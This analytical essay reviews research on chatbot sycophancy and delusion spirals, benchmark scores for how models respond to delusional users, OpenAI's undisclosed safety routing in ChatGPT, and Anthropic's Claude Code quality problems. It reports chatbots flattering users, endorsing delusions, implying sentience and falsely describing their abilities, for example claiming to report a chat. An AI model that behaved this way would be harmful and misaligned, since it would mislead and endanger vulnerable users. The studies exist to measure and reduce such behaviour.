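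Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with the impartial chatbot and happened in half of the conversations with the always sycophantic one. Even 10% sycophancy raised the rate significantly. They cite an estimate of 50% to 70% sycophancy for leading models in 2025.

Forbidding the chatbot to make things up lowered the rate, but not to the level of the impartial chatbot. If each true fact has a 40% chance of supporting a user's false suspicion, an impartial chatbot will support it 40% of the time, but one that chooses the more pleasing of two facts can support it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). Someone who suspects an AI company is especially exposed to this because there are many true facts to choose from. For example, Facebook did experiment on people's emotions without telling them, and OpenAI does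 train on users' clicks, though neither fact shows that OpenAI has singled anyone out.

The researchers then warned the simulated user that the chatbot might be sycophantic and let her estimate how much, and she spiralled far less often. Some risk remained when the chatbot flattered her in 10% to 50% of its replies, but above that she could usually tell and began to discount what it told her. When the chatbot was also limited to true facts, she spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot from 20% sycophancy upwards, because selected truths are harder to recognise as flattery than inventions are.

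The paper's title overstates the risk to a user who has been warned. A perfect reasoner who starts at even odds and has an accurate picture of the chatbot will reach odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a falsehood in at most about one in 99 conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. The high rates in the simulations come from users who wrongly assume that the chatbot is impartial. At least in the model, a false belief about how chatbots work helps cause other false beliefs, and correcting it prevents most of them. Chandra and colleagues rightly add that even a small remaining risk matters when a billion people use a product.

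Real people may benefit less from a warning than the simulated user does. Torres and Brooks both came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering them and carried on anyway. But Brooks could ask Gemini, while the simulated user hears only from her chatbot. She would also change her mind once she got enough good evidence, so the model can explain how someone becomes sure of something false, but not why a clinical delusion stays fixed.

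### How later models respond

Most of the Stanford chats were with GPT-4o. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how other models would have replied, using 589 excerpts from the conversations of 18 of the users. Each model received an excerpt ending with a user's message and wrote the next reply, which GPT-5.1 scored. The percentages below are the shares of replies that showed each behaviour.

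| Model | Misrepresented its abilities | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.1% | 1.2% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.1% | 12.3% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9% | 32.1% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.9% | 36.7% | 45.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 66.3% | 62.3% | 66.2% |
| The replies users originally got | 86.0% | 85.4% | 81.1% |

The last row is high because the researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o's new replies are a fairer baseline. GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o did in those replies, Gemini 3.1 Pro did about the same, and Grok 4.20 did worse. By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released newer models than these.

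The abilities column covers a chatbot's false claims about what it can do or has done, such as reporting a chat to OpenAI. Gemini and the human raters had agreed poorly on the code used for this column. This time GPT-5.1 did the scoring, and its agreement with people across all the codes was moderate (0.51). The large gap between GPT-5.4 and Grok is probably real, but small differences in this column mean little.

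When the researchers put 350 earlier messages before the excerpts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 41% of its replies, up from 30%. Short tests may therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is for someone who has been talking to it for weeks. The test could also make a model look worse than it is, because each model had to continue a conversation that another chatbot had already led astray.

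The researchers reached these models through the API, without the instructions and memory that come with the finished products. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference this can make. They ran 56 conversations in which another AI model played a troubled user, half through the API and half in the ChatGPT window, where research assistants pasted in the messages by hand. GPT-4o showed almost twice as much bad behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the chat window, while GPT-5 was slightly worse in the chat window. Most people use ChatGPT in the chat window, and GPT-4o behaved badly there about three times as much as GPT-5.

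Kirgis and colleagues also tested one API model twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed although its name had stayed the same. A user who noticed such a change would have had good reason to suspect an unannounced update.

### Beliefs that nobody has counted

None of these studies counts beliefs about training or experiments separately. The closest categories, "persecutory" and "conspiracy", group people who fear OpenAI with people who fear the police. The Stanford team has published its coding tool, so researchers with access to suitable logs could fairly easily add a code for claims about how a company trains or tests its chatbot.

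Even a count of how many users with delusions hold these beliefs would not show what effect the beliefs have. Suppose that 30 out of 100 users with delusions think they are in a secret experiment. If 30 out of 100 ordinary users think so too, the belief has no apparent connection with delusions. If only 5 do, there is a connection, but the delusion may have produced the belief. The Stanford and King's studies have no comparison group of ordinary users, and they include only people who came forward or whose families did. Someone with the delusion that researchers and AI companies are working together is unlikely to send her chats to either research team. The funding disclosed in both papers might add to her distrust, since OpenAI gave the Stanford team money and has funded other work by two of the King's researchers.

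To find out whether a belief about testing makes delusions more likely, researchers would have to ask people about that belief while they were well and then follow them. That would take a very large survey. If one user in 10,000 developed a delusion in a year, a survey of 100,000 users would include about ten cases.

AI companies could find out faster whether the suspicion or the delusion came first, because they already have dated conversations that may show the order. Moore and colleagues want the companies to share anonymised data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers, though some of that data would come from people who were already afraid that someone was reading their conversations.

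## Undisclosed model switching in ChatGPT

In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some emotional messages to a different model from the one the user had chosen. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* (Bellan, 2025) describes this as a response to cases in which ChatGPT had validated people's delusions, including one that led to a lawsuit over a teenage boy's suicide. Users discovered the switching before OpenAI told them it had begun. A measure meant to protect people like Torres and Brooks therefore gave many other users good evidence that OpenAI was changing their conversations without telling them.

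### From announcement to discovery

The dispute over who chooses the model had started in August, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Users who had built their work around GPT-4o or grown attached to it protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that Altman called the sudden removal a mistake and said ChatGPT would start showing users which model was in use.

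On 2 September, OpenAI announced that it would "soon begin to route some sensitive conversations" to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) gave signs of acute distress as an example and said this would happen "regardless of which model a person first selected". Careful readers could have inferred that choosing GPT-4o would no longer guarantee an answer from it. But most ChatGPT users don't read OpenAI's blog, and the post didn't give the date the change would take effect.

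On 27 September, a user on X published data showing that ChatGPT was passing messages to another model, according to a report written the next day by Lex, a ChatGPT user (*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, 2025). The data that ChatGPT sends to a browser include the name of the model that wrote each answer, and in this case the name was "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not mentioned anywhere.

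Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied on X within a day that OpenAI had "started testing a new safety routing system" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system might switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5. Routing happened separately for each message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

Turley said OpenAI had "previously mentioned" this, which was only partly true. The earlier post covered "some sensitive conversations", with acute distress as its only example, and did not include emotional topics in general. Heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger a switch.

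On 3 October, OpenAI changed the destination for sensitive messages sent to non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o, to its faster model, GPT-5 Instant. It had updated GPT-5 Instant and reported that the model now handled signs of distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did.

### What users could see

The switch was partly visible to users. The Decoder reported that since August they had been able to see which model had written an answer by hovering over the "Regenerate" button. In a complaint on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user describes repeatedly seeing a note that GPT-5 had written the reply while the menu still showed GPT-4o. The user couldn't tell whether OpenAI had substituted the model or mislabeled the answer.

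Asking ChatGPT which model was active was less reliable than Turley's statement suggested. Suppose a woman writes to GPT-4o about her father's death, and the reply sounds unlike GPT-4o. She asks which model she is talking to. Because the router treats each message separately, it may send her first message to GPT-5 and her question to GPT-4o, which correctly names itself. She then wrongly concludes that GPT-4o wrote the earlier reply too. Users also reported that questions about the chatbot's own nature could trigger a switch, so her question might instead go to GPT-5, and she might think GPT-5 had written the whole conversation. OpenAI could prevent both mistakes by giving ChatGPT a record of which model wrote each earlier answer, but Turley promised only that it would name the active model.

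### What users thought was happening

Lex's report became the best-known account of the router, and The Decoder passed on its findings as a "technical review". The report is good evidence of what users believed, but weaker evidence of how the router worked. Lex used a copy of DeepSeek to sort 48 exchanges with a ChatGPT persona called Nexus, analysed them, and concluded that the router punished adults for any sign of affection or personal connection.

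The most persuasive evidence is a pair of messages. ChatGPT did not switch models for "Distil that last reply for me", but it did for "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me." Both messages make the same request, so Lex attributed the switch to the praise and the name. But the messages came at different points in a conversation, and earlier messages may also affect the router's choice. If the router switched models for 30% of messages in that conversation for reasons unrelated to their wording, a given pair would have a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of showing exactly this pattern. Five such pairs, each sent in fresh chats, would have been much stronger evidence, because the chance of all five showing the pattern would be about one in 2,400.

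Lex also tested GPT-5 on its Auto setting, in which users let ChatGPT choose the model, so the results are weak evidence of how often OpenAI overrode a deliberate choice of GPT-4o. The report calls the router "previously undisclosed", although OpenAI had announced the plan on 2 September.

| What users suspected | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Another model was answering messages sent to GPT-4o | Confirmed | Turley's statement |
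| OpenAI was testing the system on paying customers without asking them | Confirmed | Turley called it a test, and only paying customers could choose GPT-4o |
| OpenAI had assigned users to the system at random, as in an A/B test | Unsettled | Turley did not explain how the test worked |
| OpenAI had never disclosed the plan | Contradicted | The post of 2 September |
| The router existed to save money | Contradicted for the original plan, unsettled after 3 October | The original plan used a reasoning model |
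| Any affectionate message triggered a switch | Unsettled | 48 exchanges from one user |
| The router was a form of censorship | Depends on the meaning of the word | The subject of a message affected which model answered it |

Some users suspected OpenAI of switching models to save money before the safety router existed. When GPT-5 came out, they thought its ordinary router was sending their questions to cheaper models, and OpenAI had at first cut paying customers' allowance of reasoning requests. But saving money is a poor explanation for the September plan to send GPT-4o's messages to GPT-5 Thinking, because a reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering, which usually makes it more expensive to run. The theory is harder to judge for the period after 3 October, because OpenAI has not published what GPT-5 Instant and GPT-4o each cost to run.

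Whether the router censored people depends partly on how censorship is defined. OpenAI did want different answers on certain subjects, and users could not decline them. Users also found signs of a second hidden model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", that seemed to take over when a request might be illegal. But people could still get replies on the same subjects, and no published evidence suggests that OpenAI used the router to suppress particular opinions.

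### The case for the router and the case against it

OpenAI argued that reasoning models follow its safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to persuade to break them. It was also under pressure to act quickly. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published that August, refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people who had used ChatGPT during a crisis. In later tests by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o treated simulated troubled users much worse than GPT-5 did, which supports the choice to move such conversations away from GPT-4o.

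There is also an argument for not letting users turn the router off. The people most attached to GPT-4o would probably be the first to turn it off, and they include some of the people OpenAI most wanted to protect. Torres, for example, would have had good reason to reject a model that questioned his mission.

Paying customers answered that they had bought a choice of models and were not getting it. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield quotes one who wrote that "Adults deserve to choose the model that fits their workflow, context, and risk tolerance" and called the model menu "UI theater". Nield compares their position to watching television with the parental controls locked when there are no children in the house. Lex thought the silent switch might break Australian consumer law, and pointed out that less than two weeks earlier Altman had promised to treat adults like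 adults.

Even a good detector would have annoyed many people who were not in distress. Suppose that one message in a thousand comes from someone in acute distress, and that the router catches 90% of those messages but also wrongly switches 1% of all others. The share of switched messages that come from someone in acute distress is then

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.001}{0.9\times 0.001+0.01\times 0.999}\approx 8\%.$$

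About eleven out of twelve switches would affect somebody else. OpenAI has not published the real figures. According to Turley, OpenAI also meant to switch some messages that showed no distress, which would make that share even higher.

This makes it hard to decide what to tell people. If ChatGPT had announced that it was switching models because a message seemed to show distress, it would usually have been wrong about the distress, and a man writing a sad short story might have found the announcement insulting. Lex objected that OpenAI's explanation already treated everyone affected as a potential crisis case. Someone who really was in crisis could feel rejected just as they had confided in the chatbot. A user who believed that OpenAI was watching her might take the announcement as proof.

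Not disclosing a switch carries similar risks. A chatbot that suddenly becomes more formal during a painful conversation can also make the user feel rejected, and a frightened user can invent a reason for the change or, like Torres with his vanishing message, accept one from ChatGPT. ChatGPT could instead name the model beside each answer without mentioning distress, and OpenAI could explain the possible reasons for a switch before anyone's conversation became emotional. People who wanted to keep GPT-4o would still have been dissatisfied, but they would not have had to inspect browser data to find out which model they were using.

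### What the #Keep4o campaign wanted

Research on the campaign for GPT-4o shows that the model's supporters wanted a say in OpenAI's decisions. Many also described themselves as grieving for an artificial friend, which is how the press often portrays them.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts, written between 6 and 14 August 2025, before the safety router existed. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

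Posts that mentioned a loss of choice used the language of rights more often than posts that did not (28% compared with 15%). Among the 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (52%) used the language of rights. Lai's abstract calls the loss of choice a "key catalyst" that turned private complaints into a protest, but the data show only that the two kinds of language occur together. Someone who already thinks in terms of rights may be more likely to write "forced". If Lai is right, the loss of choice helps explain the anger in September, when users learned that they did not always get GPT-4o when they chose it, seven weeks after winning back the right to choose it.

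In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the campaign for longer, collecting 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Almost half of the posts clear enough to classify made a specific demand.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain major changes, respond to users and take responsibility | 46% |
| OpenAI should restore or keep GPT-4o | 42% |
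| OpenAI should stop or reverse routing and other changes to the model's behaviour | 21% |
| Users should have more control over which model they use | 20% |
| People should stop portraying GPT-4o's users as addicted, delusional or fake | 13% |

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, classified the posts, each of which could make several demands. The two most common were for accountability and, slightly less often, for GPT-4o itself. Their order is uncertain because Wu has not yet checked the model's decisions on demands against human ones. Accountability is also a broad category that includes much more than disclosure. Still, far too many posts demanded it to describe the campaign as only grief. Giving users GPT-4o back without telling them when the router had overridden it would have met only part of what these posts asked for.

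*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the common complaint that GPT-4o's successors were cold and had lost its empathy, and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. The paper also interprets the campaign as grief over a lost attachment and "not a rational assessment of capability loss". That interpretation fits some of the posts Lai collected, but a user who is mistaken about a model's empathy can still be right that OpenAI replaced the model without telling her.

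### The end of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that it had built what people liked about GPT-4o into newer models, with settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that the vast majority of usage had moved to GPT-5.2.

The 0.1% of users who still chose GPT-4o each day were a larger group than they may seem. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of that is 700,000 people. Only paying customers could select GPT-4o, so if one user in 20 paid, the 0.1% would be 2% of those who had the option. The router may also have driven some paying users away from GPT-4o, since it made the model least dependable in the personal conversations for which many people valued it.

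OpenAI had promised notice before removing GPT-4o again, and it gave two weeks. In August, Platformer had argued for at least several months' notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users spent the two weeks building their own versions. GPT-4o stayed available to developers through the API, but on 17 February OpenAI removed the version that matched the one in ChatGPT. According to Wu, the newest fixed version left in the API dated from November 2024.

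Some of OpenAI's behaviour encouraged the belief that it wanted to be rid of GPT-4o. At the launch of GPT-5, the company asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. In November 2025, a member of its technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and added, "I hope it dies soon." Users who already suspected OpenAI's motives were unlikely to distinguish one employee's wish from the company's reasons for building the router.

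### Switching and labels since then

OpenAI ended one kind of automatic switching on 11 December 2025, after which users on the Free and Go plans got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe this as the removal of switching "for reasoning" and do not mention sensitive conversations, so the change is not evidence that OpenAI turned off the safety router. In March 2026, users could turn automatic switching between Instant and Thinking on or off in ChatGPT's settings, according to a release note copied by the website devicebase.

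Users kept finding mismatches. In the spring of 2026, a translator noticed that the tone of GPT-5.5 Thinking had changed overnight. In *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, the translator reports downloading their account data, which listed GPT-5.4 as the model behind every answer. Eleven days later, OpenAI's support staff still had not explained whether this was "a bug, a test, or something else entirely".

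Digital Today reported that in June some subscribers who had selected GPT-5.5 Pro got better results but waited much longer for them, and suspected that OpenAI was secretly testing GPT-5.6. Their theory is plausible because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, but the old model could also have produced better, slower answers if it had been given more thinking time.

The most serious reports came in August 2026, when paying customers who had selected GPT-5.6 began getting answers from GPT-5.5 mini, a smaller model. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, one user gives a record from 23 August in which the browser requested GPT-5.6 Thinking and the server returned GPT-5.5 mini, with no notice of a usage limit. Another user got an instant, error-filled reply to a hard astrophysics problem. Some users later saw warnings of suspicious activity on their accounts, and others guessed that OpenAI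 was cracking down on shared accounts or on people using VPNs to get a lower price.

That guess was at least close. In a forum reply written on its behalf, OpenAI's team explained that access to a model could be "temporarily limited based on account activity", even for paying customers, but declined to give details of the checks. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting model feature access* tells users that they "may" receive a notification when this happens, so some switches could happen without notice, as people described.

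ChatGPT still showed the model's name when a user hovered over an answer. But in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a user reports that the label read "5.6 Sol used" on answers that GPT-5.5 mini had written. If that is right, users were worse off than in September 2025, when the label at least showed that GPT-5 was answering instead of GPT-4o. A user who relied on the label in August 2026 would have thought she was getting the model she had paid for. OpenAI's team said it had improved the behaviour and closed the thread without explaining the label.

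## Complaints that Claude had secretly been made worse

ChatGPT users discovered the router because their browsers received the name of the model behind each answer. People who think that a model has got worse under the same name can judge only by its answers. In the summer of 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou seemed to have measured such a decline when they asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%. But Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. The March version called almost any number prime and the June version almost none, so the model's behavior had changed but its ability had not necessarily declined. The study also found that much less of the June version's code ran, largely because that version wrapped its code in formatting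 marks, which the researchers' test counted as errors.

Late that year, users complained that GPT-4 had become "lazy" and was leaving parts of programs for them to fill in. OpenAI replied in December that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the laziness was not intentional. One popular theory was that GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. One developer got shorter answers when he told the model it was December, but another could not repeat the result. In January 2024, OpenAI released a version that it hoped would be less lazy, without explaining what had caused the problem.

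### The bugs of August 2025

Anthropic has explained similar complaints in much more detail. In August and early September 2025, users reported that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) lists two bugs. One affected a small percentage of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model from 5 August to 4 September, with more requests affected from 29 August. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 between 26 August and 5 September. Willison (2025) notes in *Anthropic status* that Anthropic had already reported faults that affected its larger Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 models for 56.5 hours.

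A full postmortem followed on 17 September and described three bugs. The first sent some short conversations to servers set up for very long ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it misrouted 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. Once a conversation reached the wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too, so some users could get poor answers repeatedly while others using the same model noticed nothing.

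The second bug, a mistake in some servers' settings, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in the software that translates Claude's calculations into instructions for a chip, sometimes made Claude miss the most probable next word. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that developers noticed the challenge this poses. A model with the same name and weights can behave differently on different machines.

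Some users had accused Anthropic of lowering quality to save money. The company replied in the incident report that it would "never intentionally degrade model quality as a result of demand or other factors". In the postmortem, which Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, it more bluntly denied ever lowering quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load".

The bugs explain the complaints better than a plan to save money does, since producing stray Thai characters would not save money. But the users' theory was partly right, because a measure for handling demand had made Claude worse, although by accident. The routing bug became much more common on 29 August because Anthropic had changed how it spread requests across its servers. Users who thought that quality varied from hour to hour may also have been right, because the share of misdirected requests varied from hour to hour.

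Anthropic added that its privacy rules had slowed the search for the bugs, because engineers could not freely look at conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anyone who believed that Anthropic's staff read every conversation would have expected the staff to find them sooner.

### The test of plan mode

The next two episodes involve Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which reads and edits project files and runs commands. In its plan mode, Claude first studies the project and writes a plan, which the developer approves or corrects before Claude changes anything. In March 2026, a developer discovered that Anthropic was running an unannounced A/B test of plan mode with four variants, one of which capped plans at 40 lines.

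A developer in that group would have got shorter plans than a colleague with the same model and subscription. She would have been right to conclude that Anthropic had deliberately shortened them, but wrong to conclude that it had given her a weaker model, because the test changed the instructions given to the model.

It is less clear whether the cap made plan mode worse. A short plan is quicker to check, and 40 lines are plenty for a small repair. But for a change that affects dozens of files, a capped plan may leave out a step the developer would have objected to. Running the test doesn't show that Anthropic expected or wanted the short plans to be worse.

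Developers still had more reason to object to this test than to one comparing two polite endings. They use the plan to control what Claude does to their code, and many of them pay for the tool and use it for their jobs. Someone whose plans suddenly get shorter may spend hours rewriting her instructions to fix a problem she did not cause. A/B tests are usually defended on the grounds that users would have accepted either version, but whether that holds here depends on the size of the project.

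In April, Anthropic ran another test that was easier for people to see. It changed its pricing page for some visitors to say that the $20-a-month Pro plan did not include Claude Code. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company's head of growth later described this as a test on around 2% of new sign-ups. Because visitors saw different versions of the page, two people who disagreed about whether Anthropic had removed Claude Code from the plan could each have had a genuine screenshot to support their view.

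### Three changes to Claude Code

Complaints about Claude Code had been building since early March 2026. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the harness. The models' weights had not changed, and the problems did not affect developers who used Claude through the API.

| Change | In effect | What Anthropic wanted | What happened |
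|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits and slower use of customers' allowances | Claude thought less about each task |
| Deletion of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | One deletion after an hour's break | Claude Code deleted reasoning again at every later turn |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy answers | Claude wrote worse code |

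The effort setting controls how long Claude thinks before it acts. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made it slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default. It announced the change in a message inside Claude Code. Users could return to high effort with a command, but most left it at medium. After many complaints, Anthropic called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it.

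The second change went wrong in a more complicated way. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation during a task, so the reasons for earlier edits are available to the model at each new step. Anthropic also keeps a processed copy of the conversation in a cache, which makes replies faster and cheaper. Anthropic deletes this copy after a period of inactivity, so a user who comes back later has to wait while the system processes the whole conversation again. To give the system less text to process, Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning, one time only, when a session had been idle for more than an hour.

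Because of a bug, a session stayed in this mode after being idle once. At every later turn, Claude Code kept only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a step, even the reasoning for the current task disappeared. Claude kept editing files with less and less record of why it had started. Users saw it repeat itself, forget decisions and choose odd tools. The constant deletions also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast.

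The bug would not have affected a developer who finished each task in one sitting. In a short note on the postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) estimated that he spent more time in old sessions he had returned to than in new ones. He had 11 of these old sessions open as he wrote.

The third change came with Opus 4.7, which tends to write a lot. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When the complaints continued, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the word limits.

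Anthropic does not specify whether the 3% means three percentage points or 3% of the earlier score. The figure covers only the length limits, so it doesn't measure how much worse Claude Code was between 26 March and 7 April, when the other two changes overlapped. Dave Kennedy, who runs the cybersecurity company TrustedSec, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, counting defects, security problems and unfinished tasks. The two figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other.

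Nolan's article also cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. This is weaker evidence of a decline than it appears, because the rates are almost the same and come from different models, whereas the complaints were about Claude Code getting worse over a few weeks.

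Between 10 and 16 April, none of the three changes was in effect for users with up-to-date software. Someone who complained about that week may have had a run of hard tasks or encountered a fault that Anthropic did not find.

### Why Anthropic's own staff did not see it

Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones any product gets. Its staff did not see the problems in their own work, and its standard tests did not detect them.

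Two unrelated experiments helped to hide the deletion bug. One, which ran only inside the company, tested how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most sessions, even when staff tried the version customers were using. Human and AI reviewers and several kinds of automatic test had also missed the bug, partly because it appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

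An employee who told customers in late March that Claude Code worked well for her may have been honest, because she was using a different version from theirs. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version, to test every change to the system prompt on each model, and to release changes gradually when they might make Claude less capable.

Customers who kept detailed records were better placed than the staff to spot the problem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group of the chip company AMD. She analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, in which Claude read a file, edited one or ran a command. She found that, over time, Claude had stopped studying the code first and begun editing it straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower.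 Anthropic's explanation does not confirm everything in the audit, but less effort and lost reasoning would produce roughly these symptoms. Anthropic thanked the users who had posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce.

### The users who felt "gaslit"

Many customers accused Anthropic of gaslighting them, that is, of making them doubt their own perceptions by denying what they had correctly noticed. According to Nolan, the company's early messages implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Executives then said that the changes were for users' benefit and that Anthropic had listed them in its public changelog. Anthropic published the full postmortem only after that. One person on X wrote that Anthropic had "gaslit users and pretended nothing was wrong", and noted that the admission came on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

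Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at Sully.ai, complained that the Claude Code team and "people deep in AI psychosis" had been gaslighting anyone who raised concerns. He wrote that users had begun to question the quality of their own work. GPT-4o's supporters had objected to being called delusional, but Koylan, a dissatisfied customer, applied the label to the company's defenders. The label didn't help anyone in either dispute find out what had happened to the product.

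Gaslighting in the strict sense requires the company to know that the complaint is true. For the deletion bug, the evidence suggests that Anthropic did not know, since its engineers could not reproduce it. The effort setting is a harder case, because Anthropic knew from 4 March that it had made Claude think less by default and had expected a small loss in performance from its own tests. It had told users about the change, but a customer who had dismissed the message and then heard that the problem was probably her own prompts had good reason to feel misled.

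The postmortem did not restore everyone's trust. One customer appreciated it but didn't believe Anthropic had fixed everything, because Claude Code had been barely usable for the previous couple of days. Kennedy was glad of the explanation but called the month's delay "crummy".

### Deliberate change, accident and intent to harm

Users who said that Claude Code had got worse were right. Anthropic lowered the effort setting on purpose, expecting a slight loss of quality in return for speed. It also added the length limits on purpose, but expected no loss of quality. The repeated deletion of reasoning was a bug. The postmortem does not support the theory that Anthropic planned to degrade its model, and the company had no obvious reason to give programmers bad code when they could cancel and switch to OpenAI's Codex.

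A more plausible suspicion is that Anthropic was short of computing power and made Claude worse to save some. It told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. It had also suffered outages and had limited use at busy times. OpenAI's revenue chief claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing power, though OpenAI, as a rival, had an obvious interest in saying so.

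Lower effort does use less computing power, which both shortens the customer's wait and lowers Anthropic's bill, so we can't tell from the change alone which of these the company cared about. The postmortem discusses customers' costs but not Anthropic's. However, Anthropic announced the change in a message inside Claude Code and gave customers a command to switch back. This is evidence against a secret plan, since a company trying to ration quality unnoticed would be unlikely to do either.

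The deletion of old reasoning raised the same suspicion. A commenter on the forum Hacker News thought that Anthropic wanted to minimise the cost of idle sessions and that "latency" was "a convenient excuse". According to InfoQ's summary, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave a different reason there. A user who returned after an hour to a conversation of 900,000 tokens (pieces of words) could use up a large part of her allowance with a single message, because the system had to process the whole conversation again. Either motive could have led to the decision to delete reasoning once, but neither explains the bug, which made the system reprocess conversations more often and so used more computing power.

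Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. That can be true of the weights, which none of the three changes touched. But customers pay for the whole product, and Anthropic had knowingly made the product's default setting a little less capable. A user who took the statement to mean that nothing had got worse would have been mistaken.

Two complaints remained after the postmortem. One, which the postmortem does not address, came from Reddit users who noticed that Claude Code passed some tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected. They could see this only in detailed logs. Passing simple searches to Haiku may be sensible, but in an automated process nobody may notice a poor result until several steps later.

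After Anthropic announced that it had removed the length limits from the system prompt, another Reddit user found instructions there to be brief. InfoQ cites this as confirmation that the limits were still in place. But the phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", differ from the line with word counts that Anthropic said it had removed, so both accounts may be correct. The user also wrote a script to counter five faults at once and got better results. InfoQ cites this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis of the length limits, but because the script targeted all five faults together, no one can tell which part of it helped.

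### Why one user cannot tell

Suppose that Claude Code completes 80% of a developer's tasks, and that a change to the system prompt lowers this to 77%. She wants a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed (5% significance) and detects a real fall of this size 80% of the time (80% power). The number of tasks she needs with each version is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

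The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance, and with *p*₁ = 0.80 and *p*₂ = 0.77 they add up to 0.337. Dividing that by 0.03², or 0.0009, and multiplying by (1.96 + 0.84)², or 7.84, gives about 2,900 tasks per version. At 20 tasks a day, she would need almost five months with each version.

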